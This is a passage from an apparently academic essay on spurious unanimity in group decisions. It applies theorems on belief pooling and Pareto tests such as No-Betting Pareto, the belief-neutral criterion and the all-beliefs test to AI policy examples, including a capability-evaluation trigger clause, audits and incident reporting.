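More recent work looks for agreement among people who disagree about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match humans across most intellectual tasks. In March 2026, the policy research organization RAND published *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, by Predd, Baker and colleagues. They argue that to realize the benefits of AI, humanity needs an "ecosystem" in which people live alongside AI systems and keep meaningful agency, as well as a global security architecture that keeps relations between rivals stable enough to build that ecosystem. They aim to turn a polarized debate towards developing concrete strategies.

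Yuan (2026), introducing a Chinese version of the paper for a Fudan University research center, says the paper's framework centers on agency and "optionality", or keeping choices open. On this view, the underlying challenge of AGI is to preserve humanity's ability to direct its own future. Yuan highlights the paper's claim that China and the United States, though rivals, both want to keep the ability to determine their own futures.

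This is a sensible place to look for common ground, because people can want to keep their options open whatever they expect. Someone who expects AGI in two years and someone who expects it in thirty can both want humans to stay in charge, and each would still want that after adopting the other's forecast. But "meaningful agency" is the kind of phrase Stix and Maas warn about. One reader might think it requires human approval of every important decision an AI system makes, while another might think free elections are enough. A security architecture could even become a bet between governments if Washington and Beijing each joined expecting its limits to bind mainly the other.

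Forecasts matter again when people have to choose what to do. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants responded to a simulated national security crisis involving AGI. Their recommendations depended on their beliefs about timing and about how large the first mover's advantage would be.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) look for a strategy that avoids this dependence. They want the United States to concentrate on avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, partly by making its AI ecosystem more resilient and by preparing to counter adversaries' AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims neither to win the race to AGI nor to slow it down. People with very different forecasts could support it for the same reason that people with different estimates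 of fire risk buy insurance. They may still disagree about how much to spend, and someone who thinks AGI is very unlikely might not think the strategy is worth funding.

### Reasons that add up and reasons that cancel

Sunstein's idea works best when people with different theories expect similar effects, as with laws protecting endangered species. Some supporters think humans have duties to other species, others want to keep ecosystems stable, and others hope an obscure plant will yield a useful medicine. They all want species to survive and expect the laws to help.

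Their different reasons make the law easier to defend. If each of the three reasons independently has a 60 percent chance of being sound, and any one of them would be enough to justify the law, the chance that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. An official who can't judge the theories can still find the agreement somewhat reassuring.

The two forecasts behind the trigger clause do not reinforce each other in this way, because evidence for one is evidence against the other. Each group expects the outcome that the other most wants to avoid. The case for acting without shared reasons is weakest here, and Sunstein's two benefits mostly disappear. Signing gets a decision made, but one of the groups would have refused if it had forecast correctly. Leaving the disagreement alone is not especially respectful either, because colleagues who are wrong about test results may suffer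 a loss that arguing could have prevented. This differs from a disagreement about God, where declining to argue spares colleagues an attack on something central to their lives.

The dispute may not be intractable either. If the evaluators could test a few existing models before the two groups signed, the groups would have little excuse for setting their forecasts aside. Stix and Maas's case for a stopgap is stronger when the evidence will take years to arrive and the harm will come sooner. For the same reason, agreement between rival forecasters, including the joint essay on AI policy by the teams behind *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, deserves a closer look before anyone relies on it.

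### What happens when the facts come in

Any agreement can lose supporters when they learn something new. If botanists concluded that no undiscovered plant would ever yield a medicine, some people would stop supporting the endangered species law, but those who believed in duties to other species would have no reason to stop. Everyone's hopes for the law could also come true. That can't happen with spurious unanimity, because a fact that proves one side right gives the other a reason to withdraw.

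Suppose each group bases its forecast for the trigger clause on ten earlier models, of which the safety group counts nine as dangerous and the industry group counts one. If the evaluators then find dangerous capabilities in three new models in a row, the industry group's estimate rises to 4 in 13, or about 0.31, above the 0.25 at which it stops expecting to gain. If they find none in any of the three, the safety group's estimate falls to 9 in 13, or about 0.69, and the safety group has reason to withdraw instead.

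A disappointed group might stay in the agreement and lobby for easier or harder tests rather than leave openly. The two sides would then have the argument they avoided before signing, but as a dispute over how to run the evaluations. The regulator would have to deal with it with a law already in force and models waiting for approval.

Rawls offers some hope that a fragile bargain can become something better. He thinks people may first accept liberal institutions as a *modus vivendi*, then come to value them for their own sake after living under them. Toleration between Catholics and Protestants is a precedent. An industry group might similarly come to value evaluators who were fair and predictable, and mind a halt less than it had expected. But people took generations to value toleration for its own sake, while one of the trigger clause's supporters could abandon it after three tests.

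An agreement can last without being sound, though. Two groups with incompatible forecasts can cooperate for decades if nothing happens to show which of them was wrong. And some decisions are hard to reverse after the agreement behind them has collapsed. If the bridge turned out to be destroying the old way of life in L, the traditionalists could withdraw their support, but the bridge would still be there.

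## Can a planner respect every unanimous preference when beliefs differ?

When people agree on the probabilities, a planner can respect all their unanimous preferences. A planner, like Mongin's observer, ranks options for a group. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi considered people choosing between lotteries, options whose outcomes have known probabilities. He assumed that everyone, including the planner, maximizes expected utility, and that the planner is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in the group is. He proved that the planner's utility must then be a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice.

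When people share probabilities, a sum of their utilities with positive weights respects every unanimous preference, because any option that raises everyone's expected utility also raises the sum. Harsanyi showed that no other rule does this. Suppose two people are each indifferent between a certain utility of 0.5 and a fair coin toss that gives one of them 1 and the other 0. A planner who dislikes inequality might prefer the certain 0.5 for both, but this would break Harsanyi's condition because both people are indifferent.

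The theorem does not determine the weights. In *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism*, Brandl (2020) defends a simple method: rescale each person's utilities so that the worst outcome scores 0 and the best scores 1, then add them up. Under the trigger clause, both groups' utilities run from −3 to +1, so this method counts the groups equally. It assumes that the gap between best and worst matters equally to everyone, so it may give too much weight to someone with little at stake.

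### When the probabilities differ

A planner might count the two groups equally and average their forecasts to 0.5. This planner scores the trigger clause at −2 and the status quo at 0. Both groups prefer the clause, so the planner's ranking violates the Pareto principle.

Other weights or forecasts could change the verdict. Let *w* be the safety group's share of the total weight and *p* the planner's own estimate of the chance of a finding. The planner's score for the clause is then

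8(*p* − 0.5)(*w* − 0.5) − 1.

The score is −1 if the planner weights the two groups equally, whatever its forecast, and also if its forecast is 0.5, whatever the weights. A planner who adopts the safety group's forecast of 0.9 will approve the clause only if it also gives that group more than 81 percent of the weight. So to approve a clause that both groups want, the planner has to side with one of them on both facts and values.

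The problem is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied planners who form the group's beliefs only from individual beliefs and its values only from individual values. They proved that if such a planner adopts any belief that everyone shares and never picks an option when everyone prefers another, the planner must take the group's beliefs from a single person. This left open whether a planner could avoid that result by letting people's values influence how their beliefs are combined. Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, answered this by asking whether any expected-utility planner could fit one fixed set of people's preferences. Under the weak Pareto principle, the planner must copy one person's probabilities or one person's utilities, and under the strong principle,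 no such planner exists.

Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2014), in *Aggregating Tastes, Beliefs, and Attitudes under Uncertainty*, show why compromise fails with a two-person example that also applies to our two groups. Suppose the government can offer a research grant worth 1 to the safety group and nothing to the industry group, or a tax credit worth 1 to the industry group and nothing to the safety group. Option *a* pays the grant if the evaluators find a dangerous capability and the credit if they don't. Option *b* does the reverse. Each group expects 0.9 from *a* and 0.1 from *b*. A planner who weights the groups equally gets a score of 1 from either option whatever the evaluators find, and so won't prefer *a* under any probabilities.

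Changing the weights does not help. If the planner counted the industry group's utility double, halving the tax credit would restore the tie, and both groups would still prefer *a*. The planner can avoid this only by giving one group no weight and adopting the other group's probabilities. Even that violates the strong Pareto principle, because a planner who ignores the industry group is indifferent whenever the safety group is, while the principle requires it to follow the industry group's preference.

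Mongin set out exceptions in a 1993 working paper of the same title. If everyone has the same probabilities, Harsanyi's theorem applies. If everyone has the same utilities, the planner can adopt them and average the probabilities. Some compromises may also be possible when one person's probabilities or utilities are a combination of other people's.

In his later work on spurious unanimity, Mongin observed that the proof needs the Pareto principle to cover at least one case of genuine unanimity and at least one of spurious unanimity. In the example with the grant and the credit, the planner must add up utilities to respect unanimous preferences over lotteries with agreed odds. The ranking given by that sum then contradicts a unanimous preference based on conflicting forecasts. If the Pareto principle no longer applies to spurious unanimity, the proof fails.

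### Averaging beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues kept the expected-utility planner but restricted the Pareto principle to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the planner must be too. This restricted principle covers an option that depends on a fair coin, however much people disagree about other things, but not the trigger clause, because the groups disagree about the chance of a halt.

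They proved that a planner satisfies this condition if and only if its utilities are a linear combination of the individuals' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and its probabilities are a linear combination of the individuals' probabilities, with weights that sum to one. The result about probabilities is surprising because a condition about options on which people agree determines how the planner must treat their disagreements. The proof goes roughly as follows.

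1. Take an event that everyone thinks has a probability of one half, and two outcomes that the planner does not value equally. Everyone is indifferent between getting one outcome if the event happens and the other if it doesn't, and the reverse arrangement. The planner must be indifferent too, so it must also give the event a probability of one half.
2. Take two events that the safety group puts at 0.9 and the industry group at 0.1, and suppose the planner puts one at 0.5 and the other at 0.6. Since people can divide events as finely as they like, some further event lies, for each of them and for the planner, halfway between the probability that the first event happens and the probability that the second doesn't. Both groups put this further event at 0.5, but the planner puts it at (0.5 + 0.4)/2 = 0.45, which contradicts step 1. So if individuals give two events the same probabilities, the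 planner must as well.
3. Similar mixing shows that when individuals' probabilities for one event lie partway between those for two others, the planner's probability must lie the same part of the way between. Only a weighted sum has this property and also gives impossible events a probability of 0. Everyone gives a certain event a probability of 1, so the weights add up to 1.
4. The planner therefore accepts any probability that everyone else accepts. Harsanyi's theorem then applies to options with agreed odds, and the planner's utilities must be a weighted sum too.

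Conversely, if everyone agrees on the odds of two options and is indifferent between them, a planner who uses the same odds and a weighted sum of utilities will also be indifferent.

Gilboa and colleagues hoped their theorem would have some political value. If combining everyone's preferences were impossible, a ruling party might feel excused from trying to represent the people who voted against it. The theorem removes that excuse, but the party could still ignore those voters, because a planner who gives one person all the weight satisfies the restricted condition. Ruling this out requires further assumptions that make every weight positive.

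Other assumptions also lead to averaged beliefs. *Individual Sovereignty and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2026) derives them from a condition called restricted sovereignty, using nearly the same proof. Brandl obtains equal weights by adding several requirements. One is that the planner treats everyone alike. Another applies when a planner who is indifferent between two actions consults one more expert. If the expert's beliefs differ from the planner's in no way that matters to the choice, the expert's preference should break the tie.

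Brandl gives an example of why the beliefs must match. Ann is 90 percent sure that an action will lead to *a* rather than *b*, and Bill is 90 percent sure of the opposite. Each assigns a utility of 1 to the outcome they expect and 0 to the other, so both score the action at 0.9. Ann scores a safe alternative at 0.9 and Bill scores it at 0.8. A planner who had heard only Ann would be indifferent, and Bill's preference for the action would seem to break the tie. But if the planner averages their beliefs and utilities, the action scores 0.5 and the safe alternative 0.85, so the planner prefers the safe alternative.

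### Updating the average

The main objection to linear pooling is that it does not fit Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities given new evidence. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021) illustrates this with a variant of the duel between two men, A and B. A will win if he is stronger, while B will win if he is stronger or has a better weapon. Both men then learn that B does not have a better weapon.

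| | A is stronger | B is stronger | B has a better weapon | A is stronger, after the news | B is stronger, after the news |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's probabilities | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| B's probabilities | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Linear pool | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Geometric pool | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

A planner who started from the linear pool and followed Bayes' rule would end up with 0.83 and 0.17. Averaging the two men's revised probabilities gives 0.72 and 0.28. The results differ because A had thought the news 90 percent likely and B only 30 percent, so Bayes' rule gives A three times B's weight, while averaging again makes their weights equal. Dietrich notes that allowing the weights to vary with people's beliefs does not solve the problem, unless one person gets all the weight.

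The discrepancy can reverse a decision. In Dietrich's version, the men's average utility is 0.5 if A wins and −2 if B wins. The planner's original beliefs imply that if B has no better weapon, the duel is worth 0.08 and should go ahead. Once the planner learns that B has no better weapon and averages again, the duel is worth −0.19. Such a planner can't stick to its plans, and someone could exploit it with a series of bets on which it is certain to lose money. A regulator with this defect might promise to approve a model if it passes a test, then refuse after the model passes, even though the regulator has learned nothing else.

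Geometric pooling avoids the problem. For each state, the planner raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight and multiplies the results. With two people and equal weights, this is the square root of the product of their probabilities. These values do not generally add up to 1, so the planner then rescales them, as *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) explains. In the table, updating the geometric pool gives the same answer as pooling the updated probabilities.

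Dietrich proved that, except when there are exactly two states, only rules that add up utilities and pool beliefs geometrically meet three requirements. The planner must follow Bayes' rule, its preferences must change smoothly as people's preferences do, and it must respect unanimous indifference when people agree on every probability.

Dietrich makes his unanimity requirement weaker than the restricted Pareto condition because people can agree on the probability that matters to a policy even when their agreement depends on conflicting beliefs. Suppose everyone is confident that Brexit will harm the British economy, but some believe it because government advisers said so, and others because the advisers denied it and they think the advisers are usually wrong. The restricted condition would apply to these people, but Dietrich's requirement would not. His requirement would also hardly ever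 apply to real people, because they always disagree about something.

Geometric pooling also has drawbacks. Anyone whose beliefs carry weight can veto a possibility by giving it a probability of zero. The result also depends on how finely the planner divides the possibilities. Suppose the safety group's 0.9 consists of 0.89 for a biological danger and 0.01 for a cyber danger, while the industry group's 0.1 consists of 0.01 and 0.09. If the planner pools the chance of any finding, it gets 0.5. If it pools the two dangers separately and adds the results, it gets 0.29. Linear pooling gives 0.5 either way. Dietrich accepts the point but replies that real people also revise their probabilities when someone describes the possibilities in more detail, so linear pooling would not give stable results in practice either.

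The choice of pooling method does not affect the trigger clause, since both methods give 0.5 with equal weights and the planner still scores the clause at −2. The choice could matter a great deal to a regulator who has to act on a series of test results. Dietrich conjectures that no reasonable rule can satisfy both Bayes' rule and the restricted Pareto condition without taking all its beliefs from one person. Tests such as No-Betting Pareto and the belief-neutral criterion avoid the choice because they do not require a single group probability. Both pooling methods use people's stated probabilities, which can be misleading if people have private evidence.

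### Asking less of the planner

The impossibility theorems assume that the planner maximizes expected utility, with one set of probabilities and one set of values. Without this assumption, a planner can respect every unanimous preference by adding up what each group expects on its own forecast. For the trigger clause, the sum is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the planner approves. According to Dietrich, Christopher Chambers and Takashi Hayashi showed in 2006 that a planner whose values may depend on the state of the world can respect unanimity in this way.

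This planner, however, does not value outcomes consistently. In effect, it gives the safety group's utility nine times as much weight as the industry group's if there is a finding, and does the reverse if there isn't. A halt adds 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6 to its score after a finding, but −2.6 without one. A group can also gain influence over what happens in a state simply by being more confident that the state will occur, which is an odd reason to give its interests more weight.

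Alternatively, the planner could use a set of probabilities instead of one. In a model by the economist Truman Bewley, each person has a set of plausible probabilities. They rank one option above another only if it does at least as well under every probability in the set, and otherwise leave the two unranked. In a 2016 paper, Danan and colleagues applied this model to both individuals and the planner. They found that if the planner respects all unanimous rankings of this kind, every probability it considers must also be plausible to every person it gives weight to.

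If the safety group considered anything from 0.6 to 0.9 plausible, and the industry group anything from 0.1 to 0.4, no probability would be plausible to both, and the planner would have to ignore one group. Overlapping ranges would solve this but reward stubbornness. If the industry group insisted on exactly 0.1 and the safety group accepted anything from 0.05 to 0.9, the planner would have to use 0.1. Danan and colleagues avoid both problems by applying the Pareto principle only to options whose outcomes everyone values the same way. The planner may then use any weighted average of probabilities that individuals find plausible.

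They also show that attitudes to uncertainty can produce a spurious agreement. Suppose a country is considering an expensive system to protect its fish stocks from predators that thrive in warm water. Its technology and fishing sectors accept the same forecast of 2 to 4 degrees of warming, and both support the system. The technology sector wants the investment, while the fishing sector is planning for the worst case. If a neighboring country promised access to its safer waters under severe warming, the fishing sector would withdraw its support, even though its forecast had not changed.

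More recent work has made the impossibility results stricter. Nakamura (2026), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, allows degrees of plausibility. Each person assigns a penalty to every probability, and the penalty is zero for those they find most plausible. A less plausible probability then blocks a ranking only if the option does sufficiently badly under it. Nakamura proved that the planner's penalty for each probability must be at least as large as each individual's penalty multiplied by that individual's weight.

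Suppose one expert finds only a probability of 0.30 most plausible and another finds only 0.31 most plausible. At every probability, at least one of them has a positive penalty, so a planner who gave weight to both would have a positive penalty everywhere. But the planner must find some probability most plausible, which means giving it zero penalty, so the planner has to ignore one of the experts even though they almost agree. This matters less in practice, because a planner who averages probabilities this close will overrule a unanimous preference only if the gains people expect are small compared with what is at stake.

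*Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, from December 2025, extends the problem to people who have identical beliefs. In its example, two politicians, Ann and Bob, compare a reform with the status quo, which is worth 0 to both. In one state of the world, the reform is worth 30 to Ann and −70 to Bob, and in the other these values are swapped. Both consider any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible for the first state. For each of them, the reform's expected value therefore ranges from −50 to +10.

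So neither politician can conclude that the status quo is at least as good as the reform. Under a principle the paper calls Pareto*, a planner should not judge one option to be at least as good as another if nobody in the group does. But a planner who adds up the politicians' utilities gets −40 from the reform whatever happens, and so favors the status quo. The politicians' agreement is spurious because Ann's doubts depend on probabilities above 0.7 and Bob's on probabilities below 0.3. The paper proves that, as long as people's values are sufficiently diverse, a planner who follows Pareto* can give weight to more than one person's values only if those people share a single precise probability.

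Pareto* is easier to give up than the ordinary Pareto principle. Neither Ann nor Bob prefers the reform, so a planner who keeps the status quo overrides only their reluctance to rank the two options.

Restricting Pareto* to options whose outcomes everyone values in the same way removes the impossibility here too. Suppose the reform is worth 30 to both politicians in one state and −70 in the other. Ann puts the probability of the good state between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob puts it between 0.2 and 0.3. Neither can conclude that the reform is at least as good as the status quo, but a planner who considered only 0.8 would expect +10 and choose the reform. To satisfy the restricted principle, the planner must, for every pair of probabilities with one from Ann's range and one from Bob's, consider some weighted average of the two plausible.

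A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), examines people who agree on the probabilities but are unsure of their own values. As long as everyone is sure that some outcome is better than another, a planner can follow Pareto* without letting one person's values decide everything. Reserving judgment alone therefore does not cause the impossibility, which arises when people are unsure about the facts and also want different things.

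## Which tests tell robust agreement from agreement that amounts to a bet?

Agnes and Barry disagree about her company's chances, so the restricted Pareto condition does not cover their deal, although both would gain according to either forecast. A more useful test would accept that deal and still reject the duel. In 2014, economists published three such tests, mainly for financial markets. To apply any of them, a regulator works out what the parties would gain if they all shared a forecast. The tests differ mainly in which forecasts the regulator has to try.

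### No-Betting Pareto

No-Betting Pareto, proposed by Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, is the most permissive of the three tests. A unanimous preference passes only if there is some single belief that, if everyone shared it, would still lead them all to prefer the option. Nobody has to actually hold that belief.

Formally, let *g* be the status quo and *f* the proposal. A party is involved if there is at least one state in which it would not be indifferent between them. The proposal No-Betting Pareto dominates the status quo if it meets two conditions:

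1. Every involved party expects more utility from *f* than from *g*, using its own probabilities.
2. There is a probability distribution *p*₀ over the states such that, for every involved party *i*, the sum over all states *s* of *p*₀(*s*) × (*uᵢ*(*f*(*s*)) − *uᵢ*(*g*(*s*))) is greater than zero.

In the oil-price bet, Ann stakes $1 on expensive oil and Bill stakes $1 against it. This bet meets the first condition but not the second. If they both put the chance of expensive oil at *q*, Ann expects to gain 2*q* − 1 dollars and Bill 1 − 2*q*. These add up to zero, so no value of *q* makes both positive.

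The start-up passes because Agnes and Barry would both gain if they shared a belief of, say, 50 percent. Agnes has a risky idea and Barry has safe money, and the deal moves the risk to the person who minds it less. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler wanted to allow this kind of trade.

A regulator can check whether a suitable shared belief exists without trying every possible belief. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that one exists exactly when every weighted average of the parties' gains is positive in at least one state. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1 and stay the same across states.

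If everyone expects to gain under some belief, so does every composite, and each composite must therefore gain in at least one state, because nobody can expect to gain from an option that never pays. To prove the converse, suppose one player picks a state, an opponent picks a party, and the first player wins whatever that party gains in that state. A shared belief under which everyone expects to gain is a way for the first player to randomize over states and come out ahead on average, whichever party the opponent picks. By the minimax theorem, the first player can do this exactly when they have a winning reply to every way the opponent might randomize over parties, and each of those ways corresponds to a composite. *Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) proves a related theorem with a game of this kind.

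A composite that weights the two groups equally gives the trigger clause a value of (1 − 3)/2 = −1 whether or not the evaluators find anything, and this alone is enough to show that the clause fails. The composite can be read as the view of someone with an even chance of belonging to either group, who would regret the clause whatever the evaluators found.

To check the second condition, a regulator needs to know what the parties stand to gain and lose, but not what they believe. But the parties' willingness to trade can reveal that their beliefs differ. For trades in money, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler show that this happens exactly when a unanimous trade fails the test. Suppose a bookmaker knows the thresholds of 0.75 and 0.25 and sees both groups sign the trigger clause. The bookmaker can offer to pay each group $90 if it turns out to be right and collect $100 from it if it turns out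 to be wrong. Both should accept, and the bookmaker makes $10 either way. The bookmaker couldn't do this on the basis of Agnes and Barry's signatures, because two people with identical beliefs could have signed the same deal.

### Far-fetched states and small steps

Because the shared belief can be any belief, a determined lobbyist could get almost any policy to pass the test. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler point this out themselves, with an example in which Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income that they can put into a joint investment.

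| State | Abigail receives | Bart receives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 |

Abigail is certain of state 1 and Bart is certain of state 2, so both want to invest. If the three states were equally likely, each would expect 7/3, which is more than 2, so the investment passes. But both are certain that state 3 will not happen.

The trigger clause could pass in the same way if we added a state in which the evaluators' work leads to a scientific breakthrough worth 10 to each group. If the groups shared the belief that this state had a 10 percent chance, with the rest split evenly between a finding and no finding, each group would expect 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = +0.1. If the breakthrough were worth 1,000, a chance of one in a thousand would be enough for each group to expect a gain.

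Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler offer a partial defence. Abigail and Bart contradict each other, so at least one of them is badly wrong, and a cautious observer might doubt even the things they agree on. That doubt is reasonable when the extra state is a real possibility that both have overlooked, but the defence doesn't help a regulator when a lobbyist has invented the state. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept that whoever applies the test must choose the states carefully.

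As a repair, Qu proposes that the shared belief must match the parties' own beliefs about every event whose probability they agree on. In Qu's example, Alice and Bob bet on whether a pillow contains ordinary feathers or polyester, and the loser pays the winner $10 and buys a replacement for $90. The pillow may instead be a limited edition filled with goose down, in which case they sell it and make $30 each.

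| Filling | Alice's probability | Bob's probability | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0.1 | 0.8 | −$100 | +$10 |
| Polyester | 0.8 | 0.1 | +$10 | −$100 |
| Goose down | 0.1 | 0.1 | +$30 | +$30 |

Each expects to gain $1. The bet passes No-Betting Pareto because both would expect to gain if they shared the belief that the chance of goose down is 0.7, feathers 0.2 and polyester 0.1. But they agree that the chance of goose down is only 0.1. Under any shared belief that keeps this figure, their combined expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75. At least one of them must then expect to lose, so the bet fails Qu's test.

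The repair would also block the breakthrough, provided both groups think the breakthrough is impossible. But the repair is fragile, because if one group gave the breakthrough no chance and the other gave it one in a million, they would no longer agree on its probability, and the shared belief could again give it any probability. A regulator would also have to find out what the parties believe, which No-Betting Pareto was designed to avoid.

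Another loophole is that parties can reach a bet in stages. Gayer and colleagues describe two people, one certain of state 1 and the other certain of state 2, who make two changes in succession.

| | First person, state 1 / state 2 | Second person, state 1 / state 2 | Both gain if the chance of state 1 is |
|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +2 / −1 | −3 / +2 | between 1/3 and 2/5 |
| Second change | +2 / −3 | −1 / +2 | between 3/5 and 2/3 |
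| Both changes | +4 / −4 | −4 / +4 | never |

Each change passes No-Betting Pareto, but together the changes amount to a pure bet. A regulator who approved amendments one at a time could therefore end up with a law that would have failed the test as a whole. Gayer and colleagues prove that this cannot happen when the parties start with the same wealth in every state and each step only moves existing money between them, but legislation rarely meets those conditions.

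### The belief-neutral criterion

No-Betting Pareto gives a regulator grounds to doubt a bet, but not to conclude that doing nothing would be better. The status quo cannot dominate the oil-price bet, because Ann and Bill both prefer to bet. In *A Welfare Criterion for Models with Distorted Beliefs*, Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong (2014) wanted a test that could reject such a bet outright. They assume a planner who knows that somebody's belief is distorted but not whose.

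Their example is another bet about a pillow, this time between the economists Joe Stiglitz and Bob Wilson. Joe is 90 percent sure that the filling is natural, and Bob thinks the chance is only 10 percent. Bob will pay Joe $100 if it is natural, and Joe will pay Bob $100 if it is not. They can find out only by cutting the pillow open, and the winner will replace it for $50. Each therefore expects to gain 0.9 × $50 − 0.1 × $100 = $35. Yet the bet only moves $100 from one economist to the other and destroys a good pillow.

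Brunnermeier and colleagues treat a belief as reasonable if it is one of the parties' beliefs or a weighted average of them, which here means any probability from 0.1 to 0.9. They offer two versions of the criterion.

In the welfare version, the planner gives each person a weight, then adds up their weighted expected utilities, using the same belief for everyone. One option is belief-neutral superior to another if its total is at least as high under every reasonable belief and higher under at least one. If Joe and Bob count equally and each cares only about his expected winnings, the $100 cancels out and the bet costs $50 under every belief, so the status quo is superior.

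This verdict depends on the weights. Under Joe's belief, the bet is worth $35 to Joe and −$85 to Bob. If the planner counted Joe three times as much as Bob, the total would be 3 × 35 − 85 = +$20 under Joe's belief but −$220 under Bob's, so neither option would be superior.

The efficiency version avoids choosing weights. An option is belief-neutral inefficient if, for every reasonable belief, some feasible alternative would make at least one person better off under that belief and nobody worse off. Under Joe's belief, the bet moves an average of $80 from Bob to Joe. If Bob handed over $80 and they left the pillow alone, Joe would get $80 instead of an expected $35, and Bob would lose $80 instead of an expected $85. Under Bob's belief, the better alternative is for Joe to pay Bob $80, and at even odds it is for neither to pay anything. The bet is inefficient because, for each reasonable belief,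 some payment, possibly zero, is better than the bet.

The planner cannot choose the right payment without choosing a belief, which the criterion was supposed to avoid. Brunnermeier and colleagues reply that the status quo is efficient under every reasonable belief, so the planner can recommend it without deciding who should pay whom. Their argument still requires the payments to be possible. Joe and Bob can exchange money, but a safety group that fears a catastrophe may not accept cash as compensation for a fast-tracked model. If no such payment is possible, the efficiency version of the criterion might not rule out the trigger clause, even though the clause reduces total welfare.

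Both versions leave many options unranked. Suppose Bob thinks the pillow is probably poisonous, rather than polyester, and that removing a poisonous pillow from circulation would bring a benefit of $100. The bet now has a total value of −$50 if the pillow is harmless and +$100 if it is poisonous. Its expected value is −$35 under Joe's belief and +$85 under Bob's, so the planner cannot rank the bet against the status quo.

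Many disputes about AI policy resemble the poisonous pillow. Suppose a safeguard costs society 1 and prevents a loss of 3 if a danger is real. Its expected value is +1.7 to someone who puts the probability of danger at 0.9 and −0.7 to someone who puts it at 0.1. In such cases, Brunnermeier and colleagues advise the planner not to intervene. That is a natural default for a market, where people can trade without the planner's help. It is much less neutral when the parties disagree about whether to intervene, because it gives opponents of the safeguard the outcome they want.

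### The all-beliefs test

Gayer and colleagues treat the problem as a question of good faith. Suppose Ann tells her father about her bet with Bill. He replies that if she is right about the odds, Bill is making a mistake, and she should warn him instead of taking his money. He would approve only of a deal that she expected to benefit both her and Bill.

If everyone applied this standard, each party would have to gain under its own belief and under every other party's belief. Gayer and colleagues call this all-beliefs test Unanimity Pareto. It requires four calculations with two parties and a hundred with ten. Someone who gains under each of several beliefs also gains under any weighted average of them. An option that passes the test therefore passes No-Betting Pareto too, and it is superior under the welfare version of the belief-neutral criterion whatever positive weights the planner chooses.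 The test also closes the loophole with small steps, because if two changes each benefit everyone under all the beliefs, the two combined do as well.

The start-up passes this test too, since both Agnes and Barry would gain whether its chance of success is 90 or 30 percent. Gayer and colleagues contrast it with a second start-up, whose founder, Ada, has no money to invest but would have to work 16 hours a day for three years. Ada puts the chance of success at 90 percent. Her investor, Babbage, puts it at 30 percent and still expects to profit, but he would tell his own daughter not to take on Ada's role.

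Gayer and colleagues do not give a dollar value for Ada's work. If she valued it at $3 million, her half of the $9 million profit would give her an expected gain of $1.05 million on her own forecast and an expected loss of $1.65 million on Babbage's. The deal would pass No-Betting Pareto, because both would gain in expectation if the chance of profit were 90 percent, but it would fail the all-beliefs test.

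Few people would want a regulator to stop Ada, so failing the all-beliefs test is weak evidence against a deal between adults who bear the risks themselves. Qu considers both this test and the belief-neutral criterion too strict and worries that enforcing them would depress economic activity. Gayer and colleagues themselves prefer No-Betting Pareto as a starting point for policy, since it excludes fewer deals and requires less information. They suggest the all-beliefs test only as a possible second step.

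### Three AI policies compared

Suppose the government is considering two other policies alongside the trigger clause. One would require outside auditors to inspect AI developers and publish their conclusions. If there is a real danger, the audits expose it, which benefits the safety group and costs the industry group some business. If there isn't, the auditors clear the industry group, and the safety group finds it harder to argue for stricter rules. The other policy would require developers to report serious incidents to a regulator. Both groups would learn from the reports, and would learn more if the danger were real.

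The table keeps the groups' beliefs at 0.9 and 0.1. It assumes that the evaluators' tests are accurate, so the trigger clause leads to a halt exactly when the danger is real.

| | Trigger clause | Audits | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group: danger real / not real | +1 / −3 | +3 / −1 | +2 / +1 |
| Industry group: danger real / not real | −3 / +1 | −1 / +1 | +1 / +0.5 |
| Safety group's expected gain, own belief | +0.6 | +2.6 | +1.9 |
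| Industry group's expected gain, own belief | +0.6 | +0.8 | +0.55 |
| Shared beliefs under which both gain | None | Between 0.25 and 0.5 | All |
| **No-Betting Pareto** | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| Total welfare, beliefs from 0.1 to 0.9 | −2 throughout | +0.2 to +1.8 | +1.65 to +2.85 |
| **Belief-neutral criterion (welfare version)** | Worse than status quo | Better | Better |
| Safety group's expected gain, industry's belief | −2.6 | −0.6 | +1.1 |
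| Industry group's expected gain, safety's belief | −2.6 | −0.8 | +0.95 |
| **All-beliefs test** | Fails | Fails | Passes |

Both groups support all three policies, so a vote would not distinguish between the policies. Incident reporting is the safest choice because each group gains from it whether or not the danger is real. Each group only needs to be right about how much the reports are worth.

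The agreement on audits is harder to judge. If both groups put the danger at 0.4, both would still want audits, so their agreement is not a pure bet. But neither group's estimate is close to 0.4, and each thinks the other is making a mistake by signing. If evidence moved them both towards 0.9, the industry group would want to withdraw.

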